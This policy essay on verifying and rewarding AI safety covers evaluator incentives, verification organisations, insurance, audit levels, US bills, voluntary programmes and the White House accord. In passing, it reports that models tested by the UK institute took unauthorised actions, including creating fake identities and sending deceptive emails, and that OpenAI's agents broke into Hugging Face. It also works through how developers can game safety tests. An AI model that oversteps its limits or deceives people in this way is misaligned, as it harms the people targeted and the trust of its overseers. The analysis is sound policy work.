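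The model also leaves out false alarms. An evaluator that worries only about missing a problem can protect itself by calling a developer unsafe whenever it is in doubt. Paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would penalise both false alarms and missed problems.

The model does not let developers leave a strict evaluator for a lenient one, which is its most important omission for deciding who should choose the evaluator. It matches each developer with an evaluator, and the developer can respond only by working more or less safely. The model therefore supports having the government pay evaluators for vigilance, but it is not evidence that developers should choose their evaluators.

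### The case for competing verifiers

The dispute about who should evaluate AI developers is mostly about independent verification organisations (IVOs). AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (also published by the Institute for Law & AI) traces the idea to three sources. Gillian Hadfield developed it as "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes and developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Dean Ball proposed a version called "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom then turned Ball's version into model legislation.

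Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that any testing method they write into law will soon be out of date. They say private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Fathom (2026) adds that a government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. Fathom has an interest in the outcome because it expected to qualify as a certifier in California. But Bova and colleagues also find that a regulatory market balances risk reduction against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does, provided the government watches the market closely.

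AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually select and pay the verifiers, so competition could reward leniency instead of accuracy. A public licence limits this problem but does not remove it, because a verifier can be as lenient as the licensing agency allows.

This objection applies to letting developers choose their evaluators, but evaluators could instead compete for work that the agency assigns. Suppose a proper evaluation costs $2.5 million and each developer pays $3 million a year into a pool. The agency would assign each developer an evaluator at random from those with the right expertise, pay that evaluator a fixed $2.5 million, and spend the remaining $500,000 on having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the work. Evaluators whose results held up would receive more assignments. They would still have a reason to develop better tests, but the agency, not the developer, would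 judge their work.

A pool also creates problems. More evaluators would see each developer's secrets over the years. The agency could also have favourites, or quietly pressure evaluators if the government had publicly praised a developer. Publishing the assignments and the back-checks would make such favouritism or pressure easier to notice.

### Insurance instead of verifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A developer would still choose and pay its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money. The Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers act as private regulators for ordinary commercial reasons. Reducing risk lets them offer cheaper policies and win customers, and each accident they prevent after selling a policy saves them a claim. Car insurers, for example, pay for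 safety training and monitor how people drive.

A developer with a $1 billion policy and a 1% chance each year of a full claim would cost its insurer $10 million a year on average. If a new safeguard costing $2 million halved that chance, the insurer would save $5 million. It could cut the premium by $4 million in return for the safeguard, and both companies would gain. To offer this discount, the insurer needs only a good estimate of how much the safeguard reduces claims, not a score.

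The policy limit also caps the insurer's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident did $50 billion of damage, this insurer would pay $1 billion, or 2% of the harm, so it would have no more reason to prevent that accident than one that did $1 billion of damage. Insurers also care only about harm that someone could successfully claim for. If a developer made the public less safe in ways no court could trace, its premium would not change.

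CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* raises a more practical objection. Insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run, how the customers govern them or whether the safeguards they describe exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and never developed the verification methods that would have let insurers reduce risk as well as price it. An AI insurer would therefore need evaluators too. The advantage is that the evaluator would work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is too favorable.

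Two variants are meant to cover losses too large for an ordinary insurer. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers at a price that reflects each one's risk, and make this insurance compulsory for developers of models above a certain size. This would let the government influence developers directly, although someone would still have to measure the risk. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either. The other variant is a catastrophe bond, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. Investors who thought a developer reckless would demand higher payments. The definition of the disaster would matter a great deal, because the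 developer and the investors would want to define it differently.

### How much can the evaluator see?

An independent evaluator can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer controls what it sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
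|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, wider view of the company's risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
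| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A government offering rewards could use the levels to judge how much a favourable audit shows. An AAL-1 audit can confirm that a chatbot did well on a test, but a developer determined to mislead the auditor could probably do so. The government could offer the larger reward only for AAL-2, without treating either level as proof of honesty.

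The levels mostly describe access and scrutiny. Who chooses and pays the auditor is a separate problem, because an auditor with access to everything may still keep quiet to please its client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit roles. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A non-profit body under government supervision would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The US has had such a body for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

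Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that could gain from more auditing, including Fathom, the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, and the AI Underwriting Company. That is a reason to examine the paper's call for more audits carefully, but less of a reason to doubt its warnings about auditors' independence, since acting on those warnings would restrict these organisations' own business.

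### The rules in California and Congress

California's AB 1405 and the federal FRONTIER Act both address auditors' independence but leave the choice of auditor with the developer. AB 1405 became law in September 2026 together with SB 813, which means an audit can count in a developer's favour in court. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. The table compares AB 1405, as Mondaq summarises it, with the two kinds of outside check in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

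| | AB 1405 auditor | FRONTIER Act compliance auditor | FRONTIER Act IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Nobody, since audits are voluntary | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who hires it | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed bodies |
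| Financial ties | None that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and pay may not depend on the results | The Commerce Department would write the rules |
| Personal ties | Nobody who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company in the past 12 months | The report must disclose them | The Commerce Department would write the rules |

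AB 1405 also forbids auditors from evaluating their own earlier work. From 2029, auditors must register with the state before carrying out a covered AI audit in California, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration.

The state could decide that an auditor violates the rule against conflicting interests if it earns most of its income from one developer, because it would have a financial interest in keeping that developer happy. But if officials read the rule that strictly, few auditors might qualify while there are so few large clients.

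The FRONTIER Act's ban on pay that depends on results stops a developer from offering its compliance auditor a bonus for a clean report, but it leaves the auditor with a larger incentive to please the developer, which is to be hired again next year. The ban also does not cover IVOs. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write conflict-of-interest rules for them. Those rules matter more because an IVO judges whether the developer's safety framework and other precautions are good enough, while a compliance auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework.

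An IVO has a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model is "good enough." It has to judge whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree widely about that, so it would be hard to tell a lenient IVO from an honestly optimistic one.

The bill contains something close to a vigilant incentive. An IVO would lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer's failure to carry it out was to blame. An IVO that depends on its licence for its income would therefore have a strong reason to report problems. As in the model, this works only if the government finds out that the protection is inadequate. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce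 an IVO's findings, which would allow back-checks like those in Gujarat. However, the bill does not require a minimum number of these assessments.

At least once every six months, each IVO would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

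The bill would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Victims would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. This protection might persuade more organisations to become IVOs, since a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt one. But the worst financial penalty for a careless IVO would be the loss of its business, while an insurer that made the same mistake would have to pay out on the policy.

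#### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a package ready for a House vote in December.

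Trahan has since begun to rewrite it. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

It would also change the bill's effect on state laws. The original version would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers about third-party audits. AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors, so it is unclear how much of it the ban would cover. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let states keep stricter laws, but she had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

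Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a competing bill on AI testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Until Congress passes a bill, the main national commitment is the accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September, which relies on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which led the work on assurance levels, wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, when any bill that has not passed will have to be reintroduced.

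## Does it matter that joining is voluntary?

An AI developer that dislikes the terms of a tax credit, a prize or a voluntary audit can turn it down. That freedom affects who joins a programme, what buyers can infer from membership and how much reason members have to cheat. Workplace safety and pollution control offer more evidence on this than AI does, because American regulators and trade associations have run voluntary programmes in those fields since the 1980s.

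### Why let developers decline?

Voluntary programmes meet less political resistance, as Arbel argues, and they don't rule out stricter policies later. Voluntary entry also lets a government experiment while nobody is sure which safety tests work best, because a poor test then wastes the time of a few volunteers instead of burdening every developer until lawmakers change it.

Arbel adds that careful companies can act before the law requires them to. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. But decades passed before wearing one became the norm, so the example also shows how long voluntary action can take.

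Developers also have less reason to fake a result if they can decline to take part. Suppose a reward is worth 10 to a developer, but meeting the standard honestly would cost it 40. Gaming the test costs 1, and an audit has a 35% chance of catching it, in which case the developer loses the reward and pays a fine of 20. Gaming loses the developer 1.5 on average, so the developer stays out. Now suppose a law also bars developers that fail from a market worth 50. Honest compliance would earn the developer 20, but gaming would earn it 31 on average, despite the same audit and fine. Volkswagen was in a similar position when it cheated on the emissions test.

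When joining is voluntary, the developers with the worst results have the strongest reason to stay out, and a developer that already meets the standard can collect the reward without changing anything.

### Which developers would agree to a test?

Buyers could discourage refusals by assuming the worst of developers that refuse. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that if proving quality costs nothing and buyers distrust sellers that stay silent, every seller except perhaps the worst will reveal its quality. When testing costs money, some sellers stay silent.

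Suppose the quality of developers' safety work is spread evenly from 0 to 10. A test reveals a developer's quality exactly and costs the developer 2. Buyers pay each tested developer its quality score and each untested developer the average score of the untested group. If nobody has taken the test, that average is 5, so a developer gains by taking the test if its quality is above 7. Once those developers leave the untested group, its average falls, and some others gain by taking the test too.

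| Developers already tested | Average quality of the untested | Developers that gain by testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Above 7 |
| Above 7 | 3.5 | Above 5.5 |
| Above 5.5 | 2.75 | Above 4.75 |
| Above 4.75 | 2.375 | Above 4.375 |
| Above 4 | 2 | No others |

The process stops at 4. A developer of quality 4 would receive 4 after a test and keep 2 after paying for it, the same as it would receive untested. Developers below 4 don't take the test. The cut-off is twice the cost of the test, so halving the cost would halve the share of developers that go untested, and no developer would take a test costing 5 or more.

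In this example, tested developers have an average quality of 7 and untested ones an average of 2, although the test has not made anyone safer. The whole difference is a selection effect, meaning that it existed before the programme. An official who compared the two groups might still credit the programme with the difference.

A reward for testing would bring in more developers. If the government paid 1 to each developer that took the test, the cut-off would fall from 4 to 2, and the share taking part would rise from 60% to 80%. Three quarters of the payments would go to developers that would have tested anyway, but the reward may still be good value because the new participants are the less safe ones the government knew least about.

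#### Buyers who do not notice who is missing

The result fails if buyers do not notice which developers did not take the test. To notice, a buyer has to know that the test exists and that a particular developer could have taken it but did not. Someone who only compares two chatbots' advertisements may know none of this and assume that an untested developer is about average, with a quality of 5. The next table shows what happens if some buyers make that assumption and an untested developer receives the average of what all buyers would pay.

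| Buyers who overlook refusals | Developers that stay out | Reward needed to bring in even the worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 4 | 2 |
| Half | Below 6 | 4.5 |
| All | Below 7 | 7 |

Real buyers often overlook refusals. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*. Before the United States made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat dressings labelled them voluntarily, while many fattier dressings had no label. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, compulsory labels would have told them little. But the fattiest dressings lost sales once they had to carry labels. In a laboratory experiment, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021) likewise found that people were not suspicious enough when others withheld information, as they report in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*

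A government could make refusals easier to notice by publishing a list of every developer it invited, with each one's answer and the date. This would cost almost nothing and would give developers some of the extra incentive to join that a larger reward would.

### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised workplaces with good safety management since 1982. A worksite applies, and an OSHA team visits to inspect it, interview workers and check its records. To earn the top "Star" status, a site must have injury rates no higher than the average for its industry. Star sites can fly a special flag, and OSHA exempts them from routine inspections, although it still investigates complaints and serious accidents. This exemption is the earned autonomy that Bevan and Hood described in English hospitals.

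OSHA has reported that the average member's rate of injuries serious enough to keep workers from their normal duties is 52% below its industry's average. Arbel cites a figure of about half as evidence that honours work. But the programme admits only sites with low injury rates, and that rule could produce the whole difference. If injury rates in an industry were spread evenly from zero to twice the average, the sites at or below the average would have a mean rate of half the industry's, even if membership had no effect on safety. Real injury rates are not spread so evenly, but admitting only sites with low rates would still make the members' average low.

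Luck adds to the selection effect at small sites. Suppose an industry averages three injuries a year per 100 workers. A site with 50 workers that is 50% more dangerous than average would average about seven injuries in three years, but it has roughly a 20% chance of recording four or fewer, which would put it below the industry average. OSHA also lets some small sites use the best three of their last four years, which is a mild version of reporting the best of several runs.

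The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised OSHA's oversight in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Membership had more than doubled in five years, to about 2,200 sites, but OSHA's controls could not ensure that only qualified sites belonged. At 12% of sites, at least one injury rate was above the industry average. The GAO also reviewed files on 30 sites where workers had died and found no record of what the programme's staff had done in response. A study OSHA had commissioned of the programme's effects relied on members' own figures and had a low response rate.

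The programme may still make workplaces safer. Managers might fix hazards to prepare for OSHA's visit, and workers might report more problems afterwards. To measure this, researchers would need to compare members with similar sites that did not join, before and after the members entered. They would also need to check the injury records, since a site that wants to keep its flag has a reason to discourage workers from reporting injuries.

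### The EPA's Performance Track

The EPA ran Performance Track from 2000 to 2009 for factories and other facilities that promised to do more than environmental law required. An applicant needed a good compliance record, a system for managing its environmental effects and evidence of past improvements. A large facility also had to make four measurable commitments for the next three years, such as using less water or producing less waste. In return, the EPA gave members publicity, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some paperwork requirements. The program had more than 500 members when it ended.

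Members chose most of their own targets, so a facility could commit to an improvement it had already planned. Even so, in *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007), the EPA's inspector general examined 30 members and found that only two had met all their commitments. Some of the others may still have improved, since a facility that promised to cut its waste by 20% and managed 15% would count as missing its target. Most of the sampled members had better records on compliance and toxic releases than their industries, but some had worse ones. The inspector general warned that these weak members damaged the value of the programme's name.

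Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash studied the programme for years. Their *Performance Track's Postmortem* (2014) found no reliable basis for the EPA's claims that it had attracted the country's top environmental performers and improved their performance. Compared with similar facilities that had not joined, members stood out mainly for their interest in working with government and local communities. A programme that offers recognition may mostly attract companies that enjoy recognition, which are not necessarily the cleanest.

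The rewards were modest because the EPA could not excuse members from the law, and with modest rewards it could not demand much without driving applicants away. Larger rewards would have allowed stricter entry rules, but would also have given weak facilities a stronger reason to exaggerate. The EPA's new leadership closed the programme in 2009, a few months after the *Philadelphia Inquirer* criticised it.

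### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

Responsible Care began in Canada, and the main American chemical trade association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept a set of principles and adopt six codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. A company could avoid these duties only by staying out of the association. At first, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that didn't.

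In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other chemical companies. They used federal records of toxic releases from more than 3,000 facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After joining, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

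This is the reverse of the selection effect in the disclosure example, where the safest developers joined. The direction depends on whether the programme checks quality at entry. Good companies gain most from joining one that does, but when a programme only asks for a promise, a company with a poor reputation can gain more, because the public may mistake it for a typical member.

Later research partly supports the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership reduced accidents by about 69%. But in a companion study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by how toxic it was, by about 16% compared with similar plants. An explosion stops production and destroys the company's equipment, while pollution mostly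 harms other people, so members may have followed the codes where doing so also protected their profits. If AI developers behaved the same way, a voluntary programme would do more to prevent failures that embarrass them than to prevent harms nobody can trace back to them.

A programme that expels members for breaking the rules might also attract better ones. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that a forestry programme willing to expel members attracted cleaner companies. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s.

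### Voluntary government testing of AI

American developers already let the government test some models voluntarily. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests both before and after release, some of them in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

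The announcement mentions no pass mark or payment, so a developer has little to gain from faking a good result. The arrangement resembles a test-based reward, with technical feedback and goodwill as the rewards. But buyers can't tell a safe member from an unsafe one unless CAISI publishes its findings, and AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) reports that CAISI has stopped publishing them. The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could lead to softer findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more influence and money.

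Evaluators can test an open-weight model even if its developer refuses an agreement. For example, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025. But evaluators can do this only after release, when it is too late to keep a dangerous model off the internet.

#### A framework that buyers cannot see

President Trump ordered a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026. It covers advanced models that a classified test identifies as powerful at hacking, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray explains in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, and that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model. The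 order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The administration finished the details of its voluntary AI safety tests in August, but a White House official did not immediately tell Reuters which measures the tests would use or how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day, the companies at a White House meeting agreed to the framework, which the administration did not plan to publish (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The framework was still secret in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

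This secrecy stops the mechanism in the disclosure example from working. If a model has not gone through the government's review, a buyer cannot tell whether its developer refused, the model was too weak to qualify or the framework excluded it. Nolan's sources believe the framework leaves out open-weight models altogether, so their developers may be unable to volunteer even if they want to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which 27 other groups signed, asks for the standards and procedures and accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. The government could meet the most important part of this request by naming the developers that have taken part, without revealing how it tests for hacking.

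#### The British institute's access

The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent to test unreleased models. The UK's science minister has indicated that testing may stay voluntary, according to MLex's *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*.

The institute also publishes unflattering results. Nolan reports that it disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. A developer that expects such publicity has a reason to refuse the next test, but it also has reasons to agree, such as learning about the problem before customers do.

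Another government can also discourage developers from taking part. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026) cites a *Telegraph* report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute new models before release, but later reversed the request. While the request stood, a British buyer could not have taken a missing test as a sign that a model was unsafe, because the developer might only have been complying with the request.

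### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the one-page text. Each company agrees to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
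- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promise to meet to set standards and best practices, and the text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text does not choose a common auditor or testing method. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), there is no formal enforcement mechanism, and the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

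The accord resembles early Responsible Care more than OSHA's programme, because a company joins by making promises and nobody checks its safety first. The accord's main improvement on early Responsible Care is the outside auditor, but the developer chooses the auditor, and the four layers do not include publishing what the auditor finds. The accord may avoid the chemical industry's worst problem, which was that obscure companies could hide among the members. It has only six signatories, all prominent, and journalists and rivals will watch each one closely.

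The administration met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. It also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Outsiders could check whether a company does each of these things on time, except for the board committee meeting, but a company could meet every deadline with weak controls and a lenient auditor.

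ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked these agreements to the accord. The evaluators will receive some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data and unfinished models. Some of this access could reveal problems that an ordinary test would miss. However, the accord may not be the reason OpenAI granted it. OpenAI had already promised to accept embedded evaluators two weeks before signing, and it was under heavy pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Like a clean factory that joined Performance Track, it may be claiming recognition for something it would have done anyway.

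### When does a reward become a requirement?

A developer that refuses CAISI's tests, the June framework or the accord faces no formal penalty, but refusing could still hurt the company. Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards that everyone expects companies to meet, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure once their rivals have joined. Citing the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, Arbel notes that federal purchasing matters a great deal even to leading AI companies. A developer that sells to the government may therefore be reluctant to refuse its requests.

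Critics already doubt that the June framework is voluntary in practice. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, who calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Companies that make open-weight models fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed ones. If that happened, a developer shut out of the framework would lose customers even though it had never refused to join.

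The European Union has been more open about the disadvantages of not joining. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory. The European Commission said that developers who did not sign might receive more requests for information. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. These refusals suggest that the disadvantages were moderate, since a major developer accepted them, and that developers had a real choice.

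Joining can also create a legal risk that refusing does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose broken public promises mislead consumers, and Baker Botts reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company signs a precise promise, the FTC can hold it to that promise. This encourages developers to stay out or to keep their promises vague, and the accord's wording gives them plenty of room to be vague.

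A voluntary programme becomes a requirement in practice when no developer could refuse to join and stay in business. For example, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear power industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its own plants. Every operator of a nuclear plant joined. The industry's insurer considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums, and a federal regulator could close a plant. Arbel cites the institute as an example of a safety culture that came before regulation, but its success is weak evidence that a programme would work if companies could safely ignore it.

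At that point, a developer can no longer stay out to avoid the pressure to fake a result, even if no law requires it to join. The government should then protect developers and the public as it would under a compulsory test, with a published standard, a way to contest the result, and audits and fines in proportion to everything a developer would lose by failing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February 2027, 120 days after its creation on 4 October. The force is also considering how existing liability law applies to AI companies. If it proposed that courts treat compliance with the accord as evidence of reasonable care, refusing to sign or failing an audit would become much more expensive.

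## Who should be able to earn the reward?

A reward can be open to every developer on paper and still be out of reach for many of them. For example, a university laboratory with a safe chatbot may not be able to pay for an official test. People who ask for equal access to a reward can mean any of four things:

- The same eligibility rules apply to every developer.
- Every developer has the same chance to see sample questions, learn how the grader works and prepare.
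- Every developer can afford the test.
- Every developer that meets the standard receives the reward, however many others meet it too.

A programme can offer one of these without the others. Chatbot Arena let every developer test private versions of its models, but Meta tested 27 in a month while academic laboratories tested none.

Unequal preparation makes gaming easier and scores harder to compare. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose chatbot refuses 88% of fresh requests, saw 100 of the 500 test requests in advance and trained the chatbot to refuse all 100. The chatbot will score about 452. A competitor saw none of the requests, and its chatbot, which refuses 90% of fresh requests, will score about 450. The less safe chatbot ranks higher. If both developers had trained on the same 100 requests, the scores would be about 452 and 460. The ranking would then be right, although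 both scores would still be too high.

### Who decides which developers qualify?

American drug regulation offers two ways to choose who qualifies. In 2007, Congress created the priority review voucher, which gives a company a faster review of one drug after it wins approval for another drug against a listed neglected disease. Congress later added vouchers for drugs against rare childhood diseases and for medicines against threats such as chemical attacks. The company can use the voucher or sell it, often for $100 million or more. FDA officials cannot deny a voucher to a company that meets the criteria just because they dislike the company.

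But fixed criteria can reward the wrong thing. In 2014, Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher for miltefosine, a drug that patients in other countries had already used for years to treat a parasitic disease. The company sold the voucher for $125 million.

The FDA gave itself far more discretion in June 2025, when then-commissioner Marty Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The programme promised decisions in one or two months instead of the usual 10 to 12 (Psychiatric Times, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*). A drug had to fit one of five national priorities, and the company could not transfer its voucher (McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). In BioCentury's *Makary's priority pathway charts new territory linking regulatory decisions to national security*, Ridley says the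 programme "requires the government to pick winners", unlike the older vouchers. He adds that this is normal for research grants.

Some drug company executives told BioCentury that they feared favouritism toward companies with ties to the Trump administration and worried that companies might stop criticising the FDA's policies. Newsday reports that FDA leaders contacted drugmakers directly about vouchers, which left staff wondering how to award one to a company that had not asked for it. A government spokesman replied that a senior multidisciplinary committee evaluated submissions.

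Public Citizen's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program* (2026) objects that Congress never authorised the programme and that the eligibility criteria were unclear and changing. *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that industry groups also questioned the FDA's legal authority and asked for more transparency. None of these complaints proves that the FDA favoured anyone. But Congressman Auchincloss (2026) complained that the agency hid its selections and the role of political appointees, so outsiders could not rule out favouritism either.

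By November 2026, the programme seemed to be ending. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* cites a Reuters report that the FDA had shelved it. The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, but it had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May. Companies could still apply, but their applications did not advance. An FDA spokesperson told BioSpace that work under the pilot was continuing. According to Psychiatric Times, the nine products still in the programme may return to standard review.

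A discretionary reward for AI safety could disappear suddenly, so developers would be reluctant to spend money trying to earn it. Arbel's proposed charter for "safety leadership" has this weakness. Published criteria would give developers more certainty, and officials could avoid rewarding existing work, as happened with the drug miltefosine, by requiring new safety work. If some judgement is unavoidable, the government could publish each applicant's result and the reasons for the decision.

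### When the test costs more than the reward

Many rewards are worth more to large companies, even if the government does not intend this. Protection from lawsuits, for instance, is worth most to the company with the most customers who might sue. Suppose a reward is worth 1% of a developer's annual revenue and the test costs $2 million. A developer sure to pass would profit only if its revenue were above $200 million. One with revenue of $50 million would lose $1.5 million by entering, while one with $20 billion would gain $198 million. If each developer had a 50% chance of passing, the break-even revenue would double to $400 million.

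The cost of testing also makes a missing result harder to interpret. A buyer who assumes the worst of untested developers will punish some that are just too small to afford it.

The government could attract the developer with $50 million in revenue by raising the reward to 4% of revenue. But this would also raise the reward for the developer with $20 billion from $200 million to $800 million, quadrupling what it could earn by gaming the test. Reducing the cost of the test attracts small developers without making a false score more valuable. The next table compares four ways to reduce that cost for the developer with $50 million in revenue.

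| Remedy | Developer's cost | Gain or loss from entering |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | −$1.5 million |
| Government pays 90% of the cost | $200,000 | +$300,000 |
| Developer pays a fee of 0.5% of revenue | $250,000 | +$250,000 |
| Ten developers share an evaluator's set-up costs | $650,000 | −$150,000 |
| Evaluator accepts an earlier audit for three quarters of the work | $500,000 | $0 |

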